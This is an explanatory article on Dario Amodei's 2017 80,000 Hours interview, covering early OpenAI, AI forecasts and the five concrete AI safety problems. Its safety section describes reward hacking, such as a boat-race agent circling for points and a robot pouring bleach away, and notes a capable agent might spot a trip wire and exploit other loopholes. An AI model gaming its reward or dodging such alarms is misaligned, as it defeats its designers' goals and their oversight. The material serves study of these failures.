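# Dario Amodei's 2017 80,000 Hours Interview on AI Progress and Safety

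## The interview and its setting in July 2017

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In July 2017, before Anthropic existed, he worked on safety at OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco. He spoke at its office with Robert Wiblin, director of research at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people find careers that do a lot of good. Their 98-minute conversation came out on 21 July 2017 as *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, the third episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast.

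Amodei and his interviewer talked about where AI was heading, what could go wrong and how a listener might get a job working on the problem. People still read the interview mostly because of what Amodei did afterwards. He left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic the next year; by November 2026 the company was worth more than $1.5 trillion. The interview records how someone who now helps set the pace of AI development thought about it before he had a company of his own to defend.

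The interview was probably recorded in the days just after 4 July 2017. The episode page gives no recording date, but Amodei mentioned that a paper on teaching AI systems from human judgements had come out "about three weeks ago". That paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), appeared on 12 June, and OpenAI announced it a day later in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which would date the conversation to about 3 or 4 July. Wiblin also remarked that "everyone is flipping out" about North Korea's intercontinental missiles, and North Korea first flew one successfully on 4 July.

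### From biophysics to OpenAI

Amodei trained as a physicist and did his doctorate in biophysics at Princeton. He applied models from statistical physics to the brain and used techniques from physics and electronics to make measurements that could test them. He told Wiblin he wanted to understand intelligence by understanding the brain. By the time he had finished his PhD and a short postdoc, AI had started to work in a way it hadn't when he began, and building pieces of intelligence directly seemed to him a better route than "studying the messiness of the brain".

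Amodei started doing machine learning at 28 or 29. His first job in the field was at the Chinese internet company Baidu, where he helped lead Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition project that *MIT Technology Review* named one of its ten breakthrough technologies of 2016. He then went to Google. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical research problems related to accidents in machine learning systems. Its title page lists Amodei at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and a co-author, Paul Christiano, at the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei moved to OpenAI about a month later, and Christiano was also there by the time of the interview. Amodei said he went because OpenAI had very good researchers and was a place to think about safety alongside AI research already under way.

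### OpenAI at eighteen months

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a few others had announced OpenAI in December 2015. Amodei put the staff at about 55, which matches the figure in an internal email of 12 July 2017 from co-founder Ilya Sutskever, published by OpenAI (2024) in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Amodei thought OpenAI was much like DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, in its research agenda and interest in safety, but smaller and slower to hire.

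How much money OpenAI had is less clear. In his introduction on the episode page, Wiblin wrote that it had "$1b at their disposal". Amodei would not give a budget, but named the main donors as Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who gives through the foundation Good Ventures. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) reported that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The $1 billion was a commitment that Musk had wanted to announce, and he had offered to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI published those figures while Musk was suing it, so it had reason to make his share look small. Even so, the figures make it hard to believe that OpenAI had $1 billion in hand in 2017.

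Moskovitz's part is better documented. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), which advises Good Ventures on its giving, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. The grant came with a board seat for Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with another board member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from that partnership rather than the money. It disclosed in its write-up that Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy at the time.

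Wiblin asked what would happen if a nonprofit built a very profitable AI, and whether OpenAI could sell things to pay for computing power. Amodei said he had no interest in getting rich from AI, and doubted that a nonprofit could sell anything: "At this point it's just donations." That was accurate at the time but would soon change, and OpenAI's leaders were already planning for it. According to OpenAI, they had concluded early in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing. On 13 July Greg Brockman, another co-founder, noted after a meeting that Musk thought the nonprofit structure might no longer be the right one, and that Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July, the day the episode came out, Brockman wrote to Musk that the path should be a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and a for-profit combining AI research and hardware from 2018. Nothing in the interview suggests that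 Amodei knew of these talks.

OpenAI's name caused confusion from the start. Amodei, who had not been there when the founders chose it, said some people thought OpenAI was about open-source software. Others had thought it planned to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches or exceeds human intelligence across most tasks) without safety precautions and give everyone a copy. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog essay from the week of the launch, shows how seriously people took the second possibility. It opens with a parable in which well-meaning elites send every household instructions for a home-made nuclear bomb, with disastrous results. Amodei understood "open" to mean that the benefits of AI should reach everyone, assuming someone had first solved the problems of safety and control.

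Sutskever had told Musk the same thing in private. In an email that OpenAI later published, he wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, "but it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup". Still, the public's misreading was partly understandable, because Amodei's account fits the OpenAI of 2017 better than the OpenAI that launched in 2015. Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI had stressed at its launch that distributing AI broadly would reduce risk, that Open Philanthropy had disagreed, and that OpenAI's later statements had moved closer to Open Philanthropy's view.

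The safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third researcher due to join in a few weeks. By November, the page for another podcast interview, TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017), listed Amodei as Team Lead for Safety Research. Wiblin calculated that the team was about 5% of the staff, and Amodei counted three or four people doing technical safety work. Amodei said most colleagues thought the issues were worth thinking about, but many doubted that anyone could do concrete work on them yet. The field was also small outside OpenAI, with so little literature that a newcomer would have to develop their own ideas or work closely with one of the few people who had some.

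Amodei also spent time on ordinary machine learning, partly to keep up with the field. One project was Universe, a platform that let AI agents play thousands of browser games by looking at the pixels. Amodei liked it as a test bed for safety because researchers could train an agent on one racing game, move it to another, and see how it misbehaved. But the connection to the browser forced the many copies of the agent to run out of sync, which the learning algorithms handled badly. OpenAI was winding the project down in favour of a synchronous version.

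### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

Near the end, Wiblin asked Amodei to explain the difference between machine learning and reinforcement learning, and most of what Amodei said about safety depends on that distinction.

Machine learning is the broad field of getting computers to learn from data or experience instead of following rules a programmer writes. The systems in question are mostly neural networks, which pass their input through alternating linear and non-linear steps of arithmetic containing a great many adjustable numbers. In training, a procedure called backpropagation works out how much each number contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce the error. Amodei said that this is pretty much all there is to the principles of a network that recognises images. It is much harder to know what goes on inside a network after training.

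In supervised learning, a network learns to predict labels from examples. Someone collects many images, each paired with a word such as "dog", "cat" or "computer", and the network learns to map images to words. Amodei described the task as static, a "one off". The network's prediction has no effect on which image comes next.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment that responds to its actions. Amodei's example was the board game Go, in which the player and opponent take turns and the winner is known only much later. The system has to learn a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible over the whole game, and it has to work out which of its moves contributed to the result. Amodei thought this was closer to what intelligent agents do in general. People get a degree or start a family over years, constantly interacting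 with the world, and he knew of no other method that came near to capturing that. This was also why OpenAI and DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning.

The reward function is the rule that assigns the score. It is easy to write for Go or chess because a short script can check who has won, so a computer can play millions of games without anyone watching. It is harder to write for most real tasks, such as Amodei's example of a personal assistant that should schedule things and make its user's life easier without passing private information to the user's boss. A long formula for that goal will probably contain mistakes, but shortening it doesn't help because a short one can't hold enough information to describe the goal.

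*Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's notes on a talk with Amodei in early July, makes the same point more generally. An intelligent system predicts its environment, acts on the predictions, and pursues complex goals. Researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action, since tasks such as reading handwriting or winning at Go have goals that are simple to state. Amodei worried that people might reach AGI with very little practice at specifying complicated goals.

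### Advice to would-be researchers

Much of the interview's second half is about careers, the podcast's main subject. Amodei said the kind of safety work he wanted to see required a very strong background in machine learning and a deep interest in safety that goes beyond wanting self-driving cars not to crash. Plenty of people had the interest, but machine learning talent was "the limiting factor," and OpenAI did not lower its bar for people who wanted to work on safety.

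Amodei's most practical advice was a test that anyone could take at home, which was to pick a model from a recent paper, code it from scratch, and try to get it working quickly. He suggested starting with well-known reinforcement learning methods such as DQN, which DeepMind had published in 2013, and using Python and TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks. This work makes up more than half the job, so anyone who hates it will hate the research, but those who find it addictive should probably carry on. The test requires no formal education, only a graphics processor costing about a thousand dollars, and Amodei had thought about buying one for any keen 17-year-old.

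Amodei's advice on degrees depended on a person's career stage. He said a young student who wanted to do machine learning should take a PhD in it. Someone who already had a doctorate in physics or philosophy should reimplement models, then look for an internship or a place on Google's one-year Brain Residency, rather than take a second doctorate. OpenAI had people from neuroscience, mathematics and physics, as well as people with no PhD. Chris Olah, Amodei's co-author at Google, had never been to college, though Amodei warned that people without credentials have to show more ability. He advised even those who worked on safety through pure mathematics to learn machine learning, if only to know exactly what they were rejecting.

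Amodei also advised people to work in industrial laboratories, a group in which Amodei included OpenAI, rather than in academia. The laboratories had more computing power, were attracting more of the talent and had produced most of the groundbreaking work of the previous couple of years. Amodei admitted to being biased and named exceptions in Montreal, Berkeley and Stanford. But the advice had a good technical basis, which Sutskever had explained to Musk in an email of 12 June 2017 that OpenAI later released. A big cluster of computers used to let a laboratory run more experiments, but not a single much larger one, so a university group could keep up with Google. Researchers had recently learned to use hundreds of processors for one experiment, and the smallest cluster with which a group could compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100, an increase that a university could not easily match.

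The claim about talent deserves a little more suspicion, because Amodei was recruiting and Wiblin closed the episode by inviting listeners to apply for coaching towards jobs at places like OpenAI. Neither had much reason to dwell on other bottlenecks. However, Sutskever wrote in a private email in July, where he had no audience to recruit, that OpenAI as a whole was short of smart people to try out ideas, though he also asked for a great deal more hardware. 80,000 Hours returned to the subject in March 2018 with *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin, 2018). Wiblin introduced the interview with Leike, a DeepMind co-author of the human preferences paper, as partly a response to Amodei's episode.

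### How far to trust the transcript

The published text is a rough transcript. Most of its errors are harmless, such as "arms rice" for "arms race", "Bostron" for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a gap marked inaudible in the middle of a technical comparison. A few occur where the wording matters. When Amodei was asked whether it would be good for AGI to come sooner, one consideration he gave was transcribed as "some counter wrist to worry about", presumably a mistake for "counter-risks".

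80,000 Hours wrote the summary at the top of the episode page, which presents OpenAI's cooperation with DeepMind as ensuring that there is no race to deploy unsafe technology. In the interview, Amodei made the much weaker claim that friendships between the leaders of the two organisations made conflict less likely, and he said that extending this to newcomers would not be easy.

Amodei was also thinking aloud. They said they were passing on what they had understood from others about OpenAI's name, mission and finances. Very little of the interview can be scored as a forecast, because they often declined to commit themselves on larger questions. They gave no date for AGI, and the closest they came to a probability was "more than 50%", qualified with "maybe", that the way to make AGI safe will become clear as it approaches.

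The notes in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, which date from almost the same days as the interview, show the same preference for safety research that is useful as ordinary machine learning and gets feedback from experiments. They also show the same interest in understanding what neural networks do internally. Because the notes are someone else's paraphrase, they can confirm that Amodei held a view, but not how strongly Amodei expressed it to Wiblin.

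## What Amodei expected of AI progress and when

Amodei told Wiblin that AGI "definitely will eventually happen", but gave no year. When Wiblin asked whether it would be good for AGI to come sooner, Amodei said the field was "relatively early in the game" and planned to stay in research until AGI arrived, "whenever that is". Amodei preferred the term "AGI" to "superintelligence" because nobody knew whether a machine that reached human level would then quickly surpass it.

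The closest Amodei came to a forecast that month was conditional. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, notes by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, AGI might take a long time if it needed far more computing power or many new breakthroughs in learning. It might come quickly if it needed only extensions of existing methods "and a lot of scaling", meaning bigger networks, more data and more computing power. Amodei considered the quick route much riskier because people would have less time to get good at specifying goals. Kaufman did not record which route Amodei thought more likely.

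Researchers who did give dates in those years mostly expected a long wait. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers, whose combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. Amodei's answer to Wiblin is compatible with that forecast and with a much shorter wait.

### The technical route

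Amodei had firmer views on how AGI would come about. Early AI researchers had built expert systems, which reasoned logically from rules that people wrote down, and these broke easily. Amodei thought this was because what a machine sees or hears is "inherently statistical and fuzzy", so a system built only from rules will keep misreading it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made this criticism long before, though Amodei said people found his version hard to understand. By 2017 statistical systems had "pretty decisively won", and Amodei thought that people who doubted machine learning could lead to AGI had not considered the alternatives carefully. He was right on this point, as the leading AI models of 2026 are all neural networks.

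Amodei expected logic to return as a layer on top of neural networks. Amodei's friend Geoffrey Irving and colleagues were using neural networks to prove theorems, with the network choosing which lemmas (smaller results already proved) to use next. If researchers developed this approach far enough, Amodei said, a network would supply the intuition about which step to try and a symbolic engine would make sure each step was valid. Amodei thought people do mathematics roughly this way, and that a computer might do it better because its symbolic engine would never make a mistake. Such reasoning could come with formal guarantees. Amodei therefore had nothing against mathematical approaches to safety, but thought they would be more productive once researchers knew how the logic would fit with neural networks.

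Something close to this now exists in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Live Science* reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. As in Amodei's sketch, neural networks propose and a formal program checks. But the networks now do most of the reasoning, with the program serving only as a checker. It can guarantee that the proof is correct, but it can't guarantee how the agents will behave on their next task.

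Amodei looked to reinforcement learning across many environments to train agents that act in the world, though he said of a system as intelligent as humans that "I probably wouldn't literally use reinforcement learning". Universe, the project meant to supply the environments, connected agents to a browser through VNC, a protocol for controlling a computer remotely. In principle, this turned any game or web task on the internet into a training environment, which went well beyond DeepMind's work on Atari games.

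Universe failed because of a lack of synchronisation, a problem the team understood only later. Amodei did not go into the reasons, but part of the difficulty is that a browser game keeps running while the agent computes, and connection lag makes it harder to tell which action caused which result. An Atari emulator can wait for the agent after every frame, so the agent learns exactly what its action did. Amodei called the project "a little bit ahead of its time".

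That was a fair description. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that Anthropic had released its first computer-using model about 15 months earlier. Since then scores on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, had risen from about 15% to 65–70%, though Amodei thought unreliable computer use was still holding back deployment. In 2017 the agent was probably a bigger limitation than the browser connection. An agent in Universe had to learn what a button was from pixels and rewards, whereas newer agents start from a model already trained on a large part of the text on the internet.

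Amodei did not mention pretrained language models to Wiblin, which is the biggest gap in the interview's account of the technical route. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Doing this well takes a good deal of understanding. In August 2023, Amodei gave Patel an example in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Mary leaves an object in a room, and Chuck takes it away without her seeing. To predict how the story continues, a model has to work out what Mary believes.

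Amodei later said that his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford was working on GPT-1, the first GPT language model, in 2017. GPT-1 needed only a little extra training to do other language tasks, which Amodei described as "sort of halfway to everywhere". But it had learned from only about a billion words, mostly fiction, and didn't generalise well. Its successor, GPT-2, learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, and so perform a crude linear regression without having seen that exact problem before.

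Reinforcement learning then returned as a second stage of training. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that developers first pretrain a model and then train it with rewards on mathematics contests, code and a growing range of other tasks. Scores on those contests rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training brings roughly the same gain. This is much like the 2017 plan for learning across many environments, except that the agent has already learned from pretraining. Amodei also did not foresee how long pretraining would keep producing gains. He told Patel that in 2020 he had wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than scaling language models further, and that the results of more scaling had surprised him.

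Some researchers think this route is wrong even though it has worked so far. Patel raised an objection, based on the views of the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, that a machine that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built environments to learn Excel. Amodei conceded that models need trillions of words while a person needs far fewer, and called this a real puzzle. He replied that people inherit much of their knowledge through evolution, while a network starts from random numbers, so training also has to supply some of what evolution gives people. Amodei guessed that the puzzle "probably doesn't matter". He may be right about what models can do, but that does not explain why they need so much more data than people.

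### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei says they had the general explanation for all this early on. In the 2026 interview they told Patel that they still held the hypothesis they had held "all the way back in 2017", which they had set out in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It is a version of what people now call the scaling hypothesis. Clever new methods matter little, and progress depends on a few inputs, of which Amodei thought the memo listed seven:

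1. the amount of raw computing power
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which must cover a broad range
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or reaching a goal in reinforcement learning
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the arithmetic numerically stable as the network grows

The idea grew out of Amodei's speech recognition work at Baidu. He told Patel in 2023 that, as a newcomer, he had simply tried adding layers, training for longer and supplying more data, and the system improved very consistently. He assumed at first that this was specific to speech. Then Ilya Sutskever told him that the models "just want to learn", and between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern in other areas, including the video game Dota and robotics. Many people considered robotics a counterexample, but Amodei thought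 it just lacked data.

Why scaling works is still unclear. In 2023 Amodei offered a tentative explanation from physics. He suggested that language has a few very common patterns, such as the order of nouns and verbs, and a long tail of increasingly rare and subtle ones, so each tenfold increase in scale captures a bit more of the tail. He admitted that this did not explain why the improvement was so smooth. Researchers could sometimes predict a model's average error to several significant figures but could not predict when it would learn arithmetic. Amodei also did not expect scaling to produce good values, because predicting text teaches a model about facts but does not determine what its values should be.

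The date of the memo is less certain. Amodei placed it in 2017, but also said that GPT-1 "had just come out" when they wrote it, and OpenAI released the GPT-1 paper in June 2018. He also recalled that Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which makes a similar argument, came "a couple years later". Sutton posted it in March 2019, which fits 2017. By GPT-1, Amodei may have meant early results from Radford's project, or he may be off by a year. The memo appears to be unpublished, so outsiders have only Amodei's description of it, given about nine years later.

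There is some reason to treat that description with care, because in the same conversation Amodei remembered one of his written forecasts as firmer than it was. He recalled writing in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", where "that" meant AI at the level of a country of geniuses. *Machines of Loving Grace* actually said that such AI "could come as early as 2026", but that it might also take much longer.

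The best evidence from 2017 is the remark about "a lot of scaling" in Kaufman's notes, which shows that Amodei took the idea seriously, but as one of two ways things might go. With Wiblin, Amodei brought up computing power mainly as an advantage of industrial laboratories over universities. He also remembers thinking in 2019 that scaling had about a 50% chance of working. He could have written down the hypothesis while giving it even odds, so none of this shows that the memo is misdated. But it does suggest that in July 2017 Amodei strongly suspected scaling would work and was not yet as sure as the 2026 account might imply.

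### A hundred thousand copies

Wiblin also asked how much AGI would change once it existed. Some people, such as Nick Bostrom, wrote as though it could quickly solve ageing and disease, and critics replied that only nerds believe thinking solves everything. Amodei made the question more precise by imagining that someone builds an AGI tomorrow and, because it is software, makes 100,000 copies. He asked whether the copies would scan everyone's brain and extend their life indefinitely within a couple of days, or would just be "more humans to talk to".

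Amodei saw arguments on both sides. John von Neumann and Albert Einstein discovered far more than their contemporaries, and nobody knows where the ceiling on that kind of ability is. But modern science seems to have used up many of its easy discoveries. Biology might be so complicated that extra intelligence hardly helps, or it might depend on data and experiments that take time however clever the experimenter is. Machines could run experiments faster, but cells would still react at their own speed. Wiblin added that economists cannot really run experiments on recessions and have to wait for data. Amodei suggested that an AI might never understand the existing economy but could design a better one. They guessed that machines "could probably make things happen pretty fast", but with huge uncertainty, and they did not think anyone knew the answer.

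By October 2024 Amodei had come to dislike the term AGI and wrote instead of "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. The key idea in *Machines of Loving Grace* is the marginal return to intelligence, or how much a task gains from a bit more of it. Economists ask the same about labour and capital. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei listed five things that limit progress when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherently unpredictable problems, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. Given time, intelligence can find ways around some of these, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces slow animal experiments.

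Amodei based the biology forecast on an estimate that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in the field. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Amodei concluded that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Amodei was very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments need a certain number of rounds.

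This improves on the 2017 answer, though not mainly because of new evidence. The mRNA vaccines and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, came after the interview, but most of the history of biology that Amodei relied on predated it. The argument is weakest on the step from discovery to treatment. The long delay before someone thought of using CRISPR shows that cleverer people might have thought of it sooner, but it is weak evidence of how fast hospitals could use it. Amodei's evidence on speed of adoption was the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, close to a best case. In 2026 Amodei gave Patel a much worse case, the polio vaccine, which has existed for over 50 years without anyone eradicating the disease.

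Nobody can score the forecast yet, because its 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives. The 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes are a small version of the 100,000 copies, and they worked very fast. But mathematics doesn't require waiting for cells to grow, and it is the field where one would expect extra copies to help most.

### The later forecasts

Amodei began predicting dates for AI progress after 2017. The table lists the main predictions, including one from March 2025 about code. The January 2026 entry comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the risks of powerful AI.

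| When | What Amodei expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, as recalled in 2026 | About a 50% chance that scaling would work | Rests on Amodei's memory |
| August 2023 | In two or three years, a model could seem like a generally well-educated person for an hour or so of conversation | Correct, in Patel's judgement |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", or much later | Partly met, most clearly in mathematics |
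| March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | Disputed |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further | Open |
| February 2026 | 90% chance of powerful AI within ten years, and about 50% within one to three | Open |

Most of these are statements about what could happen, so they are hard to get wrong. The 2023 forecast also made an exception for a slowdown on safety grounds, and Amodei warned that a model might reach that level without changing the economy much. In 2026, Patel agreed that the forecast had come true but was disappointed, because he had expected such a system to automate a large part of office work.

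The forecast about code had a deadline, and people disagree about whether it came true. Amodei told Patel that it "happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as missed. Amodei restated the forecast to Patel without limiting it to certain companies, and added that limit only when judging the result. On the plain reading, the forecast missed, though it was right about the companies he knew best. He was more convincing about what the forecast meant. Many people took it as a claim that 90% of software engineers would be unnecessary, but writing the lines is only part of the job, and in February 2026 he estimated the total speedup from coding models at just 15–20%.

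METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, offers a more regular measure. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a January podcast episode, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and Amodei cited a METR figure of about four hours for the same model in the January essay. By November, public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

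Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so models are starting to reach the "days" in Amodei's definition of powerful AI, though they fail half the time on tasks that long. They do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Amodei had also been less sure about tasks that are hard to check. In February, Amodei was almost certain about tasks with checkable results, such as code, and slightly less so about planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR.

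Amodei's short timelines depend partly on AI speeding up its own development. In January he wrote that this loop had already started at Anthropic, and that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor on its own. METR examined the company in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. This supports Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't easily check by how much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

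Amodei runs a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress, which is a reason to discount his dates. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that a small discount would have been enough. Expert forecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, and AI researchers somewhat too little. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. If the same stretch applied to Amodei's "one to two years" of January 2026, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2032. This is a rough guess, because Todd assessed company leaders as a group and over a much shorter period.

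## The safety research programme and what became of it

In 2017 nobody could experiment on an AGI, because nobody could build one. Amodei proposed finding a problem that weak and powerful systems share, studying it in an existing system, and updating the technique as systems become more powerful. He told Wiblin that safety research should have the same range as reinforcement learning, which covers everything from crossing a grid to playing Go. For example, a speech recogniser that encounters an unfamiliar accent has a small version of the problem facing an AGI that learned in a simulation and then has to act in the real world.

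Amodei's main reason was that people reason badly without feedback. Someone can easily build a long chain of argument about a machine that doesn't exist and have great difficulty noticing which step is wrong. He had been unhappy that the AI safety community wrote about AGI as an abstract agent with a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), because writing about it this way left many assumptions unstated. Mainstream machine learning researchers mostly thought AI safety was about malevolent machines attacking their creators. Amodei wanted to show them that there was ordinary research to do.

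In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Kaufman raised the point that companies might be expected to do safety work anyway if it was so ordinary. Amodei replied that they will do too little of it because its benefits come more in the long run than the short run. The field also had more promising directions than researchers, so a few people's interests could decide what got explored.

A more serious objection came from some colleagues at OpenAI, who saw the safety team's work as machine learning with no clear connection to AGI. Amodei agreed that they might be right if the final systems were different enough. But he thought little would be lost, because the work would still be useful machine learning and it would turn out that "we couldn't have worked on safety until later". That last conclusion doesn't follow. If his experiments failed to carry over, this would show that they came too early,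 but other early work might still have helped.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, approached AI safety through mathematics and formal logic. Amodei allowed that some of this work might be productive, but was "pretty suspicious" of anything without an empirical feedback loop. MIRI's researchers had a good reply. Trial and error only works if people survive the errors, and a technique they have tested only on systems weaker than themselves could fail the first time they use it on a stronger one. However, this doesn't give anyone a way to check whether the mathematics describes the systems people will build. In a strategy update in January 2024, MIRI said it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research, including the experimental kind, was very unlikely to succeed in time.

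### The five concrete problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, illustrates its five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. In his interview with Wiblin, Amodei divided the problems into those where the designers chose the wrong objective and those where the objective was right but something went wrong in learning.

Reward hacking is a case of giving a system the wrong objective. Amodei's example was a boat race in Universe, OpenAI's collection of browser games. The player is meant to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the way, and the researchers could not change the scoring. The agent found a small lagoon full of targets, which also made the boat go faster. It circled there without finishing the race, which was the correct way to get the most points. Amodei concluded that a small change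 to the reward can change behaviour a lot, and that people can read a reward function, think they understand it, and be completely wrong about what it will lead to.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists several causes of reward hacking. One is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once someone makes it a target. A robot that cleans more usually uses more bleach, but if its reward depends on bleach use, it may pour the bleach down the drain. One proposed defence is the trip wire, a deliberate loophole that sets off an alarm when an agent exploits it. A capable enough agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while exploiting other loopholes.

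Negative side effects come from what the objective leaves out. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its way, and nobody can write down all of what Amodei called the "10,000 other things you care about". Penalising all change to the room doesn't work, because the robot would then try to stop people from changing anything. The designers could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the robot is already holding something heavy.

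Scalable supervision deals with the shortage of human attention. People may know what they want but lack the time to judge every action, so the system has to guess from a few judgements how they would judge the rest. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask about every object. Amodei grouped this with problems of wrong objectives. The paper puts it in a separate group because the designers know the right objective but can't practically check it often.

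Distributional shift is a failure in learning that Amodei had seen in speech recognition, where a network trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could work perfectly for American speakers but terribly for British or Indian ones. The more notorious case was a Google photo-labelling system that tagged a Black person's picture of themselves as a gorilla. Amodei explained that most of the people in its training photos were white, and that the network gave no warning when a photo was unlike those it had trained on. Google's staff had even thought about this sort of problem beforehand.

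The fifth problem, safe exploration, is how to keep an agent that learns by trial and error from trying anything disastrous. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Amodei did not name this problem in the interview.

The list was meant to be practical and describes real failures, but it concentrates on the designers' objective and the learning process. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the definitions to real cases and looked for aspects of those cases that such frameworks miss. The photo-labelling error included some of these aspects, because people chose the training photos and decided the product was ready to release.

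### Learning from human preferences

The safety team's main result in 2017 was *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which addressed reward hacking and scalable supervision together. The researchers did not write a reward function. They trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict which behaviour a person would prefer. Training is a loop:

1. The agent acts, at first randomly, and the program takes pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, from its behaviour.
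2. A person watches a pair and picks the better clip, or calls it a tie. If the person can't tell, the program discards the pair.
3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the choices collected so far.
4. The agent trains by reinforcement learning to earn as much of the predicted reward as it can.
5. The agent's new behaviour provides new clips, and the process repeats.

The reward model assigns a number $\hat r$ to each moment of a clip. Adding these up gives totals $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two clips, and the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

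$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

If the totals are 3 and 1, the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is $e^3/(e^3+e^1) \approx 20.1/22.8$, or about 88%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 10 and 8 would give the same answer. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players to predict who will win. Training then corrects the model a lot if the person picks the second clip, to which it gave only a 12% chance, and only a little if the person picks the first.

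People sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, so the researchers also assumed that 10% of answers were random. This assumption lowers the 88% to about 84% and caps the model's confidence in any choice at 95%.

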